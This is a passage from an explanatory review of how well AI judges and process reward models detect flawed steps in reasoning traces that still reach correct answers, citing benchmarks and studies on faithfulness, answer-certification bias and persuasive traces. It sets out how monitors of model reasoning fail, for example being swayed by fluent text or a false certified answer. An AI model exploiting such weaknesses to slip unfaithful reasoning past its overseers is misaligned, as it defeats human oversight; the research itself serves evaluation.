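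The test also fails if the model does not treat the text as its own. Companies that offer models only through an online service generally do not let users write part of the model's private reasoning, so Han and colleagues presented the flawed reasoning to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an earlier reply and asked them to continue it. The models sometimes called it the user's reasoning and criticised it. On mathematics, Claude scored 87% and GPT-5.1 scored 13%. The researchers left both models out of their main comparison because the scores may depend on whether the models treated the reasoning as their own.

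Some researchers change the model's internal states instead of the text. *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) found in a pilot on eight prompts that this often had almost no effect on the answer, but the model tested was tiny.

### Combining the evidence

A flawed positive and an edit are more informative together than separately. Suppose a model writes that the numbers from 1 to 100 form "50 pairs of 100", never corrects this, and answers 5,050. A researcher changes the 100 to 103, deletes everything after it and has the model continue several times. The possible results point to different explanations:

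| Result after the change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model answers 5,150. | It uses the number on the page, so the original 100 may have been an isolated slip. |
| It says that each pair adds up to 101 and answers 5,050. | It read the number and repaired it openly. |
| It answers 5,050 every time, with no correction. | The written number did not produce the answer. |
| It gives various other answers. | The edit confused it, and the test is inconclusive. |

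The third result is strong evidence that the text did not produce the answer. The written argument depends on a step that contains an error, yet the answer is correct and stays the same when the step changes. Luck could explain a single correct answer, but not the same correct answer after different wrong numbers. A written correction can't explain it either, because the text never corrects the error.

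In the earlier invented example, with false alarms included, a flawed positive raised the probability that the model had worked independently of the text from 20% to 37%. Suppose the third result would occur in 90% of the flawed positives where the model worked independently of the text and in 10% of the others. Seeing that result after the edit would raise the probability further, to about 84%.

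The silent recoveries that Yee and colleagues found come close to this combination. In the clearest cases, the model gave the original answer despite a changed number in a critical step, and nothing in the text showed how. For small errors on GSM8K, this happened in 6% of GPT-4's responses, 26% of Llama's and 63% of Claude's. But the researchers had planted those errors in sound traces. To learn about a flawed positive, they would need to edit a step the model itself got wrong. The nearest case is the small arithmetic models trained on noisy data, described earlier, because the models that wrote many flawed positives were also the ones whose answers stayed the same after an edit.

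Even the third result applies only to the step the researcher changed. Testing the rest of the trace requires more edits, each with repeated samples. Macar and colleagues drew 100 continuations for every sentence in some of their experiments, and they say this much sampling makes their method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it works.

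## Whether judges can find the broken step

To follow up a flawed positive, a researcher can edit the flawed step or carry it through the rest of the argument, but has to find it first. With thousands of traces to check, researchers need a judge model to find it. *C2-Faith*, a benchmark from March 2026, plants errors at known positions and tests how well judges find them.

### One bad step in a good solution

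The researchers took 450 solutions from PRM800K in which human labellers had marked every step as correct and useful. The solutions have 8 to 30 steps, with a median of 13. The researchers picked a random step from the middle of each solution and had a language model rewrite it so that it still looked plausible but no longer followed from the steps before it. The rewrite might flip an inequality, swap two quantities or apply the wrong rule. In one example, "5! = 120" became "4! = 24", which is true but is not the calculation the solution needed.

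They left every other step unchanged, so the later steps still lead to the original answer. The altered traces are in effect artificial flawed positives.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3.1 served as judges, and each did two tasks. In the single-step task, the judge read the trace up to the altered step and decided whether that step followed. In the whole-trace task, it read the full trace and named the first step that did not follow, or reported that there was none. The judges also did both tasks on the unaltered solutions, which gives their false-alarm rates.

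| Judge | Single step: errors caught | Single step: false alarms | Whole trace: errors detected | Whole trace: exact step named | Whole trace: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

*C2-Faith* says it tests "causality" here, but the term only means that a step follows logically from earlier ones, so this is a test of soundness. Because the altered step does not record any model's reasoning, the results don't show whether a judge can recognise an unfaithful trace.

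When judging single steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most errors but also rejected nearly three in ten good steps. o4-mini caught almost as many errors, with about a third as many false alarms. When judging whole traces, all three judges detected most of the errors but also reported errors in 40% to 55% of the sound solutions.

The judges were much worse at locating errors than at detecting them. In 26% to 33% of the altered traces, the judge correctly reported an error but pointed to the wrong step. When a judge flagged an altered trace, the step it named was within two steps of the error 76% to 81% of the time. All three judges tended to name a step that was too early, perhaps because they stopped at the first one that looked suspicious. A nearby step is good enough for a person who will read the passage, but not for a program that edits whichever step the judge names.

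Some of the false alarms may occur because the published prompts for these tasks give the judge the steps but not the problem. A step that uses a condition stated only in the problem could then seem unsupported.

Judges also missed some kinds of errors more often than others. The altered steps that o4-mini caught contained far more mathematical symbols than the ones it missed. It caught 93% of changed numbers and 95% of changed operators, but only 81% of the 37 substantially reworded steps. When explaining why it accepted a bad step, it tended to assert that the step "directly follows" without checking anything.

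These error rates would badly distort a count of flawed positives. Suppose 1,000 traces have correct answers and 160 of them contain an error, the rate Yeadon and colleagues found in physics solutions. At its whole-trace rates, o4-mini would flag 151 of the 160 flawed traces and 339 of the 840 sound ones. Fewer than a third of those 490 flags would be correct, and only 109 would locate the real error.

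### Missing steps

The same researchers also tested whether judges notice gaps. They deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges to score from 0 to 4 how much of the necessary reasoning was left. A score of 3 means most relevant steps are present, and 2 means several important ones are missing.

A typical 13-step solution has eight middle steps, so deleting 70% of them removes six. The three judges' average scores were still between 2.9 and 3.3, while the reference scores averaged 2.2. GPT-4.1, one of the judges, also produced the reference scores, this time with access to the original solution and a list of the missing steps. Because the reference scores came from one of the judges and no person checked them, the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

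The judges were too generous, and by an amount that varied between traces. Even at 70% deletion, their scores correlated only weakly with the reference scores (0.33 for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3.1). With 10% of the middle steps deleted, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 95% of the traces full marks.

This weakness matters because Miracle Steps, the flaws that most clearly suggest an unfaithful trace, are jumps over missing reasoning. A judge that overlooks gaps could miss the most informative flawed positives. But Miracle Steps may be easier to notice than random deletions, since a deleted step is sometimes obvious enough for any reader to fill in.

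### Newer judges and natural errors

These three judges date from 2025. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang and colleagues tested newer judges on errors that models had made themselves. On the competition problems in Hard2Verify, GPT-5.4 caught 83% of the wrong steps, and the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged 15% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 63% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 57%, each with a false alarm rate of about 10%.

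These rates are no better than o4-mini's on planted single steps, but the task is harder because the solutions come from leading models working on recent Olympiad-level problems. Natural errors are also harder to spot from the surrounding steps, because later steps usually build on them, while a planted error conflicts with the steps after it.

A fairer comparison uses the same benchmark and prompt. Hard2Verify reported a Balanced F1 of 85.8 for GPT-5, and Wang and colleagues got 85.3 when they repeated the test with GPT-5.4. The margin of error is about 3 points, so there is no sign of progress between those two versions. Models released since then may do better.

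Judges still struggle with longer traces. On DeltaBench, which contains long traces from reasoning models, GPT-5.4 caught 62.5% of the sections that human annotators had marked as wrong or unhelpful. It also flagged about 39% of the other sections, and only 17% of its flags matched the annotators' marks.

### How a trace can persuade a judge

A judge may approve a bad step because the text around it reads well. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) studied a closely related effect in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. They asked ten judges whether answers were correct, with and without showing them the reasoning behind each answer. The judges had to reply without reasoning first, which may have made them easier to persuade.

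These are some of the results on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. "Passed" is the share of answers that the judge accepted, and "accuracy" is the share of its verdicts that were right:

| Source of the answers | Judge | Passed: answer only | Passed: with reasoning | Accuracy: answer only | Accuracy: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (23.2% correct) | Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 88.0% | 58.2% | 33.2% |
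| Qwen3-8B (23.2% correct) | GPT-4o | 44.0% | 41.2% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-8B (23.2% correct) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 18.8% | 75.8% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (46.4% correct) | Qwen3-8B | 46.6% | 94.2% | 75.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (46.4% correct) | GPT-4o | 52.8% | 91.6% | 88.0% | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (46.4% correct) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.8% | 69.8% | 90.0% | 55.8% |

The small model Qwen3-8B accepted most wrong answers when given the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the same reasoning to find mistakes and became more accurate. But reasoning from the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 misled every judge tested. Claude's accuracy fell to 55.8%, compared with the 53.6% it would have scored by rejecting every answer.

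Tu and colleagues suggest that a trace can remain consistent after an early mistake. In one example, the model placed a Green Day song on the wrong album and then gave a coherent account of who appeared in the song's video. The later steps didn't contradict the mistake, so a judge needed outside knowledge to catch it.

With the reasoning, Qwen3-8B passed 99% of the answers to GSM8K's easy mathematics problems. Because 94% of all the answers were correct, its accuracy as a judge rose from 75.2% to 94.6%. On 140 answers to competition problems, half of them wrong, its pass rate rose from 70.7% to 92.1% and its accuracy fell from 67.9% to 57.9%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell less, from 95.7% to 90.0%.

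The researchers also tested how much fluency matters by inserting four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, into each trace. The answers stayed the same, but GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the statements came at the start and to 39.2% when they came at the end. With four false statements at the start, the pass rate was 23.4%, so the interruption affected this judge more than the falsehoods did.

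These judges were assessing answers, not looking for errors, so the study doesn't measure how often judges miss a bad step in a fluent trace. It does suggest that errors in polished traces will be harder to catch, and that judges may wrongly flag traces that wander, as reasoning models' traces often do. Rewritten reasoning can also mislead judges that assess the work of AI agents.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

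A judge can correctly reject a trace but misidentify the error in it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, note that research on overseeing AI has mostly checked whether judges reach the right verdict, and far less often whether they identify the real problem. They published five sets of solutions in which experts had marked the errors, in subjects from medicine to the constructed language Lojban. On some of the tasks, human experts did better than the best models of the time.

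Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a paper at the ACL conference, measured how often judges give the same reasons as people. They used pairs of responses that human experts had compared, along with the experts' explanations. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate reasons, and the researchers kept the cases with three to seven. Each judge then listed five reasons of its own and chose the better response. Another model matched the two lists, using each reason only once so that a single vague remark could not count several times. The resulting score is:

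rationale consistency = average of (human reasons that the judge also gave ÷ all human reasons)

OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the better response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one case, a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Both judges correctly preferred response B. o3 checked the lengths, found that response A never named the product, and gave three of the experts' four reasons. o3-mini gave none of them. It cited B's emoji and its label "Under 100 Characters" as strengths, without checking that the label was accurate.

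The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4. The score measures agreement with particular experts, and a judge may have good reasons that the experts left out, so 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of the model's reasons were bad. A judge's stated reasons may also differ from whatever produced its verdict. The paper calls the mismatch between correct verdicts and poor reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model hiding its goals, but a judge can choose correctly for a poor reason without hiding anything.

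In the researchers' experiments, training a judge only on its verdicts made its reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the reward also required reasons that matched the experts', rationale consistency rose to 0.37 and one-sided praise almost disappeared. Verdicts also improved, with the larger of two trained judges scoring 82.0% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, compared with 75.7% when trained on verdicts alone.

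A judge that only labels reasoning "sound" or "flawed" can easily be right by luck, because it has just two options. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar problem in models comparing two responses, which often chose the right one but gave a flawed critique. But when models solved competition problems, their reasoning and their answers rarely differed in correctness. Naming the exact step that fails is therefore much better evidence that a judge has found the error than a correct verdict alone.

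### Panels of judges

Using several judges helps most when each one misses a lot. Wang and colleagues compared ways of combining five judges on Hard2Verify. These are the results for a panel of leading models and a panel of smaller open ones, with false alarms worked out from the published figures:

| Panel | Method | Wrong steps caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models | Best single judge (GPT-5.4) | 82.8% | 15.0% |
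| Leading models | Debate | 87.1% | 18.1% |
| Leading models | Any judge's flag counts | 88.4% | 24.4% |
| Leading models | Majority vote | 63.0% | 7.4% |
| Smaller open models | Best single judge (gpt-oss-120b) | 50.3% | 6.5% |
| Smaller open models | Debate | 77.4% | 15.4% |
| Smaller open models | Any judge's flag counts | 78.5% | 19.7% |
| Smaller open models | Majority vote | 38.2% | 2.2% |

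Debate greatly improved the smaller models' results but added little to GPT-5.4's. Majority voting scores poorly on Balanced F1, the researchers' preferred measure, because it misses many errors. But about 40% of the steps in Hard2Verify are wrong. The share is probably much lower in traces with correct answers, where false alarms matter more.

Suppose such traces contain 5,000 steps, of which 100 are wrong. At the rates in the table, the smaller models would catch 77 of the wrong steps by debate but raise about 755 false alarms. By majority vote, they would catch 38 and raise about 108 false alarms. Debate is better if a person will check every flag, and majority voting is better if the flags will be used as evidence without being checked.

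The same trade-off affects an estimate in *C2-Faith*. All three of its judges caught 80% of the planted errors on single steps, and they seldom missed the same ones. The researchers suggest that a panel of the judges could therefore catch more than 98%, though they did not test this. If one judge's flag were enough to reject a step, and the judges' false alarms were independent, the panel would also reject about 44% of good steps.

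### Checking one step at a time, and naming the error

Judging each step separately requires more model calls, and small error rates add up over many steps. o4-mini wrongly rejected 10.4% of good steps in the single-step task. If those mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag about 76% of sound 13-step traces, compared with the 40% it flagged when it read traces whole. The true figure is probably lower, because mistakes are likely to cluster in harder traces.

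Another remedy is to make the judge say exactly what is wrong, as the *Reasoning Jury* prompt does. GPT-5.4 had a Balanced F1 of 83.9 with this prompt and 85.3 with the less strict Hard2Verify prompt, which also asks for reasons. The difference is within the margin of error, so the extra demands did not make the judge better at finding wrong steps.

The explanations were still useful. Wang and colleagues had a panel of four open models review 1,920 traces by Nemotron 3 Super on problems from the 2026 AIME. The panel flagged 877 of them, and Nemotron tried those problems again. It answered 71.2% correctly when it saw only which steps the panel had flagged, and 76.2% when it also saw what the panel thought was wrong and how serious it was, so at least some of the explanations must have identified real problems.

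The panel flagged 372 of the 384 traces with wrong answers, but also 505 of the 1,536 with correct answers. Anyone searching for flawed positives would start with those 505, though some may be sound, and others may contain only minor errors or errors the model later corrected. The researchers did not check the panel's explanations against human judgment, and they warn against taking them at face value.

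A stricter method makes the judge commit to its evidence before it reaches a verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges write notes with quotations, locked the notes, and then had the judges score two summaries using only those notes. To test the method, they showed judges two equivalent summaries with misleading labels for who or what had written them, then revealed the true labels. Judges using locked notes changed their verdict 5% to 22% of the time, compared with 76% to 85% for judges that gave a verdict without them.

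Asking judges to reason through a list of criteria, without locking the notes, hardly reduced these reversals. Judges that did this were also easier to sway with padding or a confident tone than judges that gave a verdict directly. The tests used only five small open models, and the results had no reported margins of error. The tests also involved summaries, where a judge can quote the source to support its notes. For a wrong step in a proof, there may be no such passage to quote, and the judge would have to work out for itself that the step fails.

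## Whether judges check the argument or the answer

A judge that has the right answer can detect that a trace with a wrong answer contains an error without reading any of the steps. Flawed positives, which reach the right answer despite an error in the working, test whether a judge can assess an argument, because the judge has to find the error in the working itself. Overall scores can hide a failure on this test because flawed positives are usually a minority of the flawed traces (less than a quarter in ProcessBench, for example).

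Yeadon and colleagues designed their physics study to separate the ability to check an argument from the ability to check an answer. They gave the same solutions to eight judges and varied what the judges knew about the correct answer.

### How the researchers labelled the solutions

The 237 traces are three models' solutions to 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 questions hard enough that leading models still fail many of them. The researchers kept only text questions that needed several steps of reasoning, and they did not plant any errors in the solutions.

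Each trace needed one label for whether the final answer was correct and another for the first false step, if there was one. Physicists labelled 174 traces. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 labelled all 237 by criticising each other's verdicts over five rounds. The lead author then combined the two sets of labels, settling disagreements without seeing which source each label came from.

On the traces that both had labelled, the physicists and the models agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the answer was correct and 79.3% of the time on whether there was an error. When both named a step, they named the same one only 51.4% of the time, though random choice would have given 15.1%. In a pilot with six human annotators, pairs agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but 43% of the time on the exact step. A judge's low localization score may therefore partly reflect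 uncertainty about where the first error is.

The final labels gave 130 sound traces with correct answers, 83 flawed traces with wrong answers, and 24 flawed positives. The labels for the flawed positives are the least certain, since the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24.

### What knowing the answer changed

The judges ranged from Qwen3-32B, a fairly weak open model, to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each had to decide whether a trace contained an error and name the first false step. The main conditions differed in what the judge knew:

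- *Blind*: the judge saw the problem and the trace, but no reference answer.
- *Hint*: it also saw the reference answer, which the prompt described as unverified.
- *Certified*: it saw the same answer, which the prompt described as known to be correct. The prompt also warned that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.
- *Revise*: it saw its own blind verdict again, then the certified answer, and could change its mind.

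These are the averages for the eight judges. The recall figures for the two groups of flawed traces come from combining published averages, so they are approximate:

| Measure | Blind | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| Specificity | 0.655 | 0.757 |
| Recall on wrong answers | about 0.65 | about 0.95 |
| Recall on flawed positives | about 0.52 | about 0.44 |
| Exact localization | 0.261 | 0.379 |

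Giving the judges the certified answer greatly raised their balanced accuracy on physics, and even the unverified answer raised it to 0.712. But nearly all of the improvement in finding errors came from traces with wrong answers, where recall rose by 0.299. On flawed positives, recall fell by 0.083, or two traces per judge. The 95% confidence interval for this change runs from −0.196 to +0.030, so certification may have done no harm, but there is no sign that it helped. For all eight judges, the change in recall was more favourable on wrong answers than on flawed positives.

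Certification also nearly erased the difference between strong and weak judges on wrong answers, because comparing two answers takes much less skill than checking a derivation. Qwen3-32B caught 96.2% of wrong answers and Fable 5 caught 98.8%, although their balanced accuracies without the answer were 0.528 and 0.844.

Among the 154 traces with correct answers, average balanced accuracy rose only slightly, from 0.586 to 0.597. The judges became more likely to pass any trace that ended in the certified answer, so they wrongly flagged fewer sound traces but also caught fewer flawed ones.

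The *revise* condition shows the same pattern in judges that had already given a verdict. After seeing the certified answer, they flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer traces they had previously passed, but only 18.0% of the flawed positives. Compared with a control in which they were only asked to reconsider, they also withdrew 41 percentage points more of their flags on sound traces and 19 points more on flawed positives, where the flags had been right.

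Knowing the answer helped the judge detect errors more than it helped locate them, partly because many of the new flags marked a step after the first error. The share of flawed traces with such late flags rose from 21% to 35%. A judge that worked backwards from a wrong conclusion might make this mistake, but the experiment cannot confirm that explanation.

### A rule that reads no reasoning

A very simple program could also use the certified answer. It would flag a trace if the final answer differed from the certified one and pass it otherwise. On these 237 traces, the program would flag all 83 wrong answers, miss all 24 flawed positives and pass all 130 sound traces:

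recall = 83 ÷ 107 = 0.776

specificity = 130 ÷ 130 = 1

balanced accuracy = (0.776 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.888

This is higher than both the average judge's score with the same certified answer (0.796) and Fable 5's score without it (0.844). But the program doesn't read the reasoning, so it cannot identify a faulty step or catch a flawed positive.

The program does well because most of the flawed traces have wrong answers. If half of the flawed traces had correct answers, its recall would be 0.5 and its balanced accuracy 0.75. A judge's overall score on such a test therefore depends partly on how often errors in the test set lead to a wrong answer, which is unrelated to the judge's ability to follow an argument.

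### Swapping the certified answer

Flawed positives might be harder to catch than other flawed traces, since many of the 24 errors were side remarks or slips that the model repaired. To rule this out, Yeadon and colleagues ran another experiment with seven of the judges that kept each trace the same and changed only the answer presented as correct in the prompt.

Suppose a trace for 36 + 59 contains the false step "6 plus 9 is 14" and ends in 94. The normal prompt gives 95 as the correct answer, which conflicts with the trace. The swapped prompt gives 94, so the judge sees the same false step, but a supposedly reliable source now supports the conclusion.

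The researchers did this with 82 of the traces that had wrong answers. Certifying the trace's own answer lowered the rate at which judges flagged these traces by 0.659 compared with certifying the true answer (95% confidence interval 0.602 to 0.711), and by 0.389 compared with showing no reference answer. The false certificate therefore led judges to accept errors they would have caught with no reference answer, an effect beyond the loss of useful information.

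In 177 cases, a judge had already named the exact first error without seeing any reference answer. The judges passed only 2 of these traces when the prompt labeled the true answer as correct, but they passed 98 when it labeled the trace's own wrong answer as correct.

The researchers then tried the opposite change on 50 sound traces. They certified a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question, which conflicted with the trace's correct conclusion. The flagging rate rose by 0.580 (0.451 to 0.699). In 83% of the 199 new flags, the judge placed the error in a middle step of the reasoning rather than in the conclusion. If the labels are right, those steps contain no errors, and a researcher who planned to edit the broken step and see whether the answer changed would have edited a sound one.

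Stronger judges were just as vulnerable. Without a reference answer, Fable 5 flagged 83% of the traces with wrong answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84%. When the prompt labeled those answers correct, the rates fell to 19% and 27%.

Yeadon and colleagues point out that trusting a certificate can be rational. In this set, 45% of all traces contain an error, but only 16% of those with correct answers do. When a judge is told that an answer is correct, it is therefore reasonable to drop a doubtful objection, but much less reasonable to drop a clear one, since false steps can precede correct answers. The prompt included this warning.

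False certificates also occur by accident. The researchers closely examined 99 questions and considered the reference answers to 16 of them wrong or physically defective. They used corrected answers in their own tests, but other evaluations may not. If a model gives the same wrong answer as the benchmark, a judge that relies on the benchmark's answer will tend to approve the reasoning too.

Related experiments show that judges often, but not always, rely on a supplied answer. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), five models marked answers to 1,151 school and textbook questions. The average error of their combined marks was 12.7% of the available marks when they were given no solution, 8.3% with the correct solution and 31.6% with a deliberately false one. The models still mostly ranked better answers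 above worse ones. In *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four judges checked the values AI agents pass to software tools. They tended to prefer a wrong value that appeared in their input to a correct one whose source the researchers had hidden.

By contrast, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found that judges often ignore a supplied answer that contradicts their own knowledge. When the researchers replaced the reference answers to factual questions and asked judges to grade against the replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by as much as 48.7 percentage points because it kept relying on its own knowledge, whereas GPT-5's fell by less than 3. Judges may be more likely to follow the supplied answer on hard physics problems, where they are less confident, but none of these studies tested that directly.

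### How many flags on correct answers are right

Without the reference answer, the average judge in the physics study caught about 52% of the flawed positives and passed about 66% of the sound traces. Applied to the 154 traces with correct answers, those rates give:

| Trace | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 flawed | 12.5 | 11.5 |
| 130 sound | 44.2 | 85.8 |

share of flags that are right = 12.5 ÷ (12.5 + 44.2) = 0.22

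Before the judge reads a trace with a correct answer, the chance that the trace contains an error is 16%. A flag would raise that chance to 22% and a pass would lower it to 12%, so neither verdict would change it much.

This calculation uses averages over the panel, so it does not describe any particular judge. The panel includes weak models that nobody would choose for this job, such as DeepSeek-V4 Flash, which flagged 94.5% of all traces. Fable 5 was far more selective. Its published rates imply about 5 false alarms on the sound traces and 7 to 12 correct flags on the flawed positives, so roughly 60% to 70% of its flags would be right. But it would still miss at least half of the flawed positives.

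The flags look less useful as evidence of unfaithfulness. Only 2 of the 24 errors were in the argument for the answer, so at most 2 of the average judge's roughly 57 flags could point to such an error.

The main limitation of Yeadon and colleagues' study is the small number of flawed positives. The reference labels add some uncertainty, because the annotators knew the correct answers and may have overlooked subtle errors in traces that reached those answers. The swapped-answer results are more secure, because the main comparison depends only on which final answers were wrong, and annotators rarely disagreed about that. However, all of the errors were ordinary mistakes, and nobody had trained the models to hide them, so the study does not show how often judges would miss reasoning written to deceive them.

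### Pupils who are right for the wrong reasons

Teachers also have to spot faulty reasoning behind correct answers. To work out (−8) − (−5), a pupil might take 5 from 8 to get 3, then put a minus sign in front because the question contains negative numbers. The result, −3, is right, but the same method would give −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the answer is 3. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) tested whether models notice this kind of misconception.

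They used 20,964 pupils' answers to 15 questions on Eedi, a mathematics teaching platform. Each answer came with a short explanation, which expert raters had labelled. In 343 cases, or 1.6%, the pupil gave the right answer for a wrong reason. Two questions accounted for 71% of these cases: the subtraction above, and one that asked for the missing number in A/10 = 9/15. In both, a common wrong method gives the right answer with the chosen numbers. When the researchers excluded those two questions, right answers for wrong reasons were no more common on questions that pupils could answer by following a memorised rule than on questions that required understanding.

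The pupil's explanation can be faithful even though the method is wrong, as with cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. The study therefore tests whether judges can recognise bad reasoning, rather than whether they can spot explanations that misreport it.

T5, a small model that the researchers trained for the task, told right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly but caught only 57% of the misconceptions behind right answers. The researchers estimated how much each part of the input had influenced T5, and found that the pupil's answer had more influence than the explanation when T5 missed a misconception and less when it caught one.

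Gemini 3 Flash, which had no special training, caught 84% of the hidden misconceptions and passed 94% of the pupils whose reasoning was sound. Hidden misconceptions are so rare that even these rates would produce many false alarms, which Imran and Bulathwela estimate at about 4.3 for each genuine detection. Their estimate appears to apply the false alarm rate to all pupils, including those with wrong answers. Applied only to pupils with correct answers, the same rates give about 2.6.

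They also gave Gemini 3 Flash 400 faulty solutions from PRM800K, half with correct answers and half with wrong ones. It detected the error in 83% of the solutions with correct answers and 93.5% of those with wrong answers. This gap is much smaller than the one that certification produced in the physics study. The two groups may also have contained different errors.

A follow-up, *The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026), tested Gemma 4 as a judge of pupils' work with and without a mark scheme. With the mark scheme, Gemma 4 caught 84% of the hidden misconceptions but wrongly flagged 18.0% of pupils with sound reasoning, or about eight false alarms for each genuine detection. Without it, the model caught the same share but wrongly flagged 25.4%. As in the physics study, reference material helped the judge to pass sound work but not to find flaws behind correct answers, even though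 this mark scheme described the expected method and not just the answer.

The follow-up also let the model label an explanation as too brief to judge, instead of only sound or mistaken. This option matters because explanations in this dataset average 16 words, and a teacher can resolve many unclear cases by asking the pupil another question. It would also suit a judge reading a model's trace that leaves out steps.

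### Solving a problem and grading a solution

One might expect a model that can solve a problem easily to be good at grading solutions to it. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, found that this often fails when the solution has the right answer. They took school and competition problems with sound solutions and made 1,001 faulty versions that kept the original answer, in four ways:

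- They removed a premise from the question, so that the solution relied on a fact the grader had not seen.
- They shuffled the steps of the solution.
- They deleted an essential step.
- They replaced the solution with a circular argument, written by a model.

Nine models solved the original problems and graded solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 meant flawless reasoning. Each model solved at least 94.7% of the problems, gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions, and withheld full marks from at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers. But when a flawed solution had the right answer, OpenAI's o1 noticed or penalised the flaw only 25.2% of the time and GPT-5 only 51.6%. Fable 5 did best, at 83.4%.

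The researchers also tested 195 people on problems based on the school questions. Participants solved 80.8% of the problems and correctly marked down 74.5% of the flawed solutions that had right answers, so their grading was only slightly worse than their problem-solving. The models' scores also cover harder problems, so comparing the percentages directly is unfair to the models.

Some of the models' apparent failures are disagreements about what counts as a flaw. A solution with shuffled steps may contain no false statement, and GPT-5.4 described one as out of order but logically sound. However, the instructions included an example of shuffled steps that deserved a low mark. They also listed logical leaps as a fault, but none of the six examples showed a missing step, and people did little better than chance on solutions with missing steps.

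One circular solution was to a problem about a boy with 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. It cited an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserted that there were 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation it did not contain. Sun and colleagues count this as a failure, but the solution does include the fact that 20 and its double add to 60, which is enough to check the answer.

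In a clearer case, a problem describes a 60-mile bicycle trip on which the rider stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. A solution with a missing step went straight from the 40 miles left after the first stop to a distance of 25 miles between the stops. DeepSeek-R1 noticed that the solution never used the 15 miles, but excused the gap by assuming that the student had subtracted them "internally". A judge that fills in missing steps this way would also excuse Miracle Steps.

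The judges' reasoning suggests how this happens. They often solved the problem themselves, confirmed that the answers matched, and then overlooked the flaw or invented an excuse for it. The excuses largely disappeared when the answer was wrong. Another model sorted these reasoning traces into categories and agreed with human labels only about three quarters of the time, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

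Sun and colleagues also probed the internals of gpt-oss-20b to estimate whether the model represented a solution as valid. When the model went on to accept a flawed solution, the estimate started near 50% and rose above 80% by the time the model gave its verdict.

They then tested whether the answer caused the mistaken verdicts. They took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models reversed between 50% and 87% of their verdicts. Replacing only the models' internal activity associated with the answer reversed between 52% and 86%.

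This shows that the answer strongly affected the verdict, but it is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. Adding 1 to the answer creates a new error, because the last line no longer follows from the working. A careful grader could reject the altered solution for that reason alone, without noticing the original flaw. The swapped-answer experiment in physics avoids this problem because the trace stays the same.

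Process reward models have a similar weakness, even though they are trained to judge individual steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rejected 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but 67.8% of those with right answers. It rejected only 49% of flawed solutions with a missing step. The problems were all mathematical and the flaws were artificial, so the rates may differ for errors that models make on their own.

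### How to report a judge's results

Yeadon and colleagues recommend that anyone testing a judge's ability to check reasoning include a condition without the reference answer, report recall separately for wrong answers and flawed positives, and report localization alongside detection. A judge that sees the reference answer can still be useful for purposes such as filtering training data, but its overall score should not count as a measure of how well it follows an argument.

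A rule that only compares answers is a useful baseline and is easy to compute. If a judge given the reference answer scores below this rule, as the average judge did in the physics study, its overall score is not evidence that it read the reasoning. Results on flawed positives should also include the number of false alarms among traces with correct answers, since recall alone would have ranked DeepSeek-V4 Flash first.

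Another easy check is to swap the certified answer, which requires no new traces or labels for individual steps. If the judge's verdict on the same trace then changes, the cause must be the new answer or random variation between runs. Repeating the original prompt a few times would show how much the verdict varies at random.

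## Whether process reward scores track the reasoning, and what training on them does

A PRM's score is useful evidence about a trace only if it falls when the logic breaks and stays the same when only the presentation changes. Researchers test this by altering the question or the trace and comparing the scores. Other researchers use such scores as a reward in training, which raises the question of what has changed in the model if the scores go up.

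### Removing or changing the question

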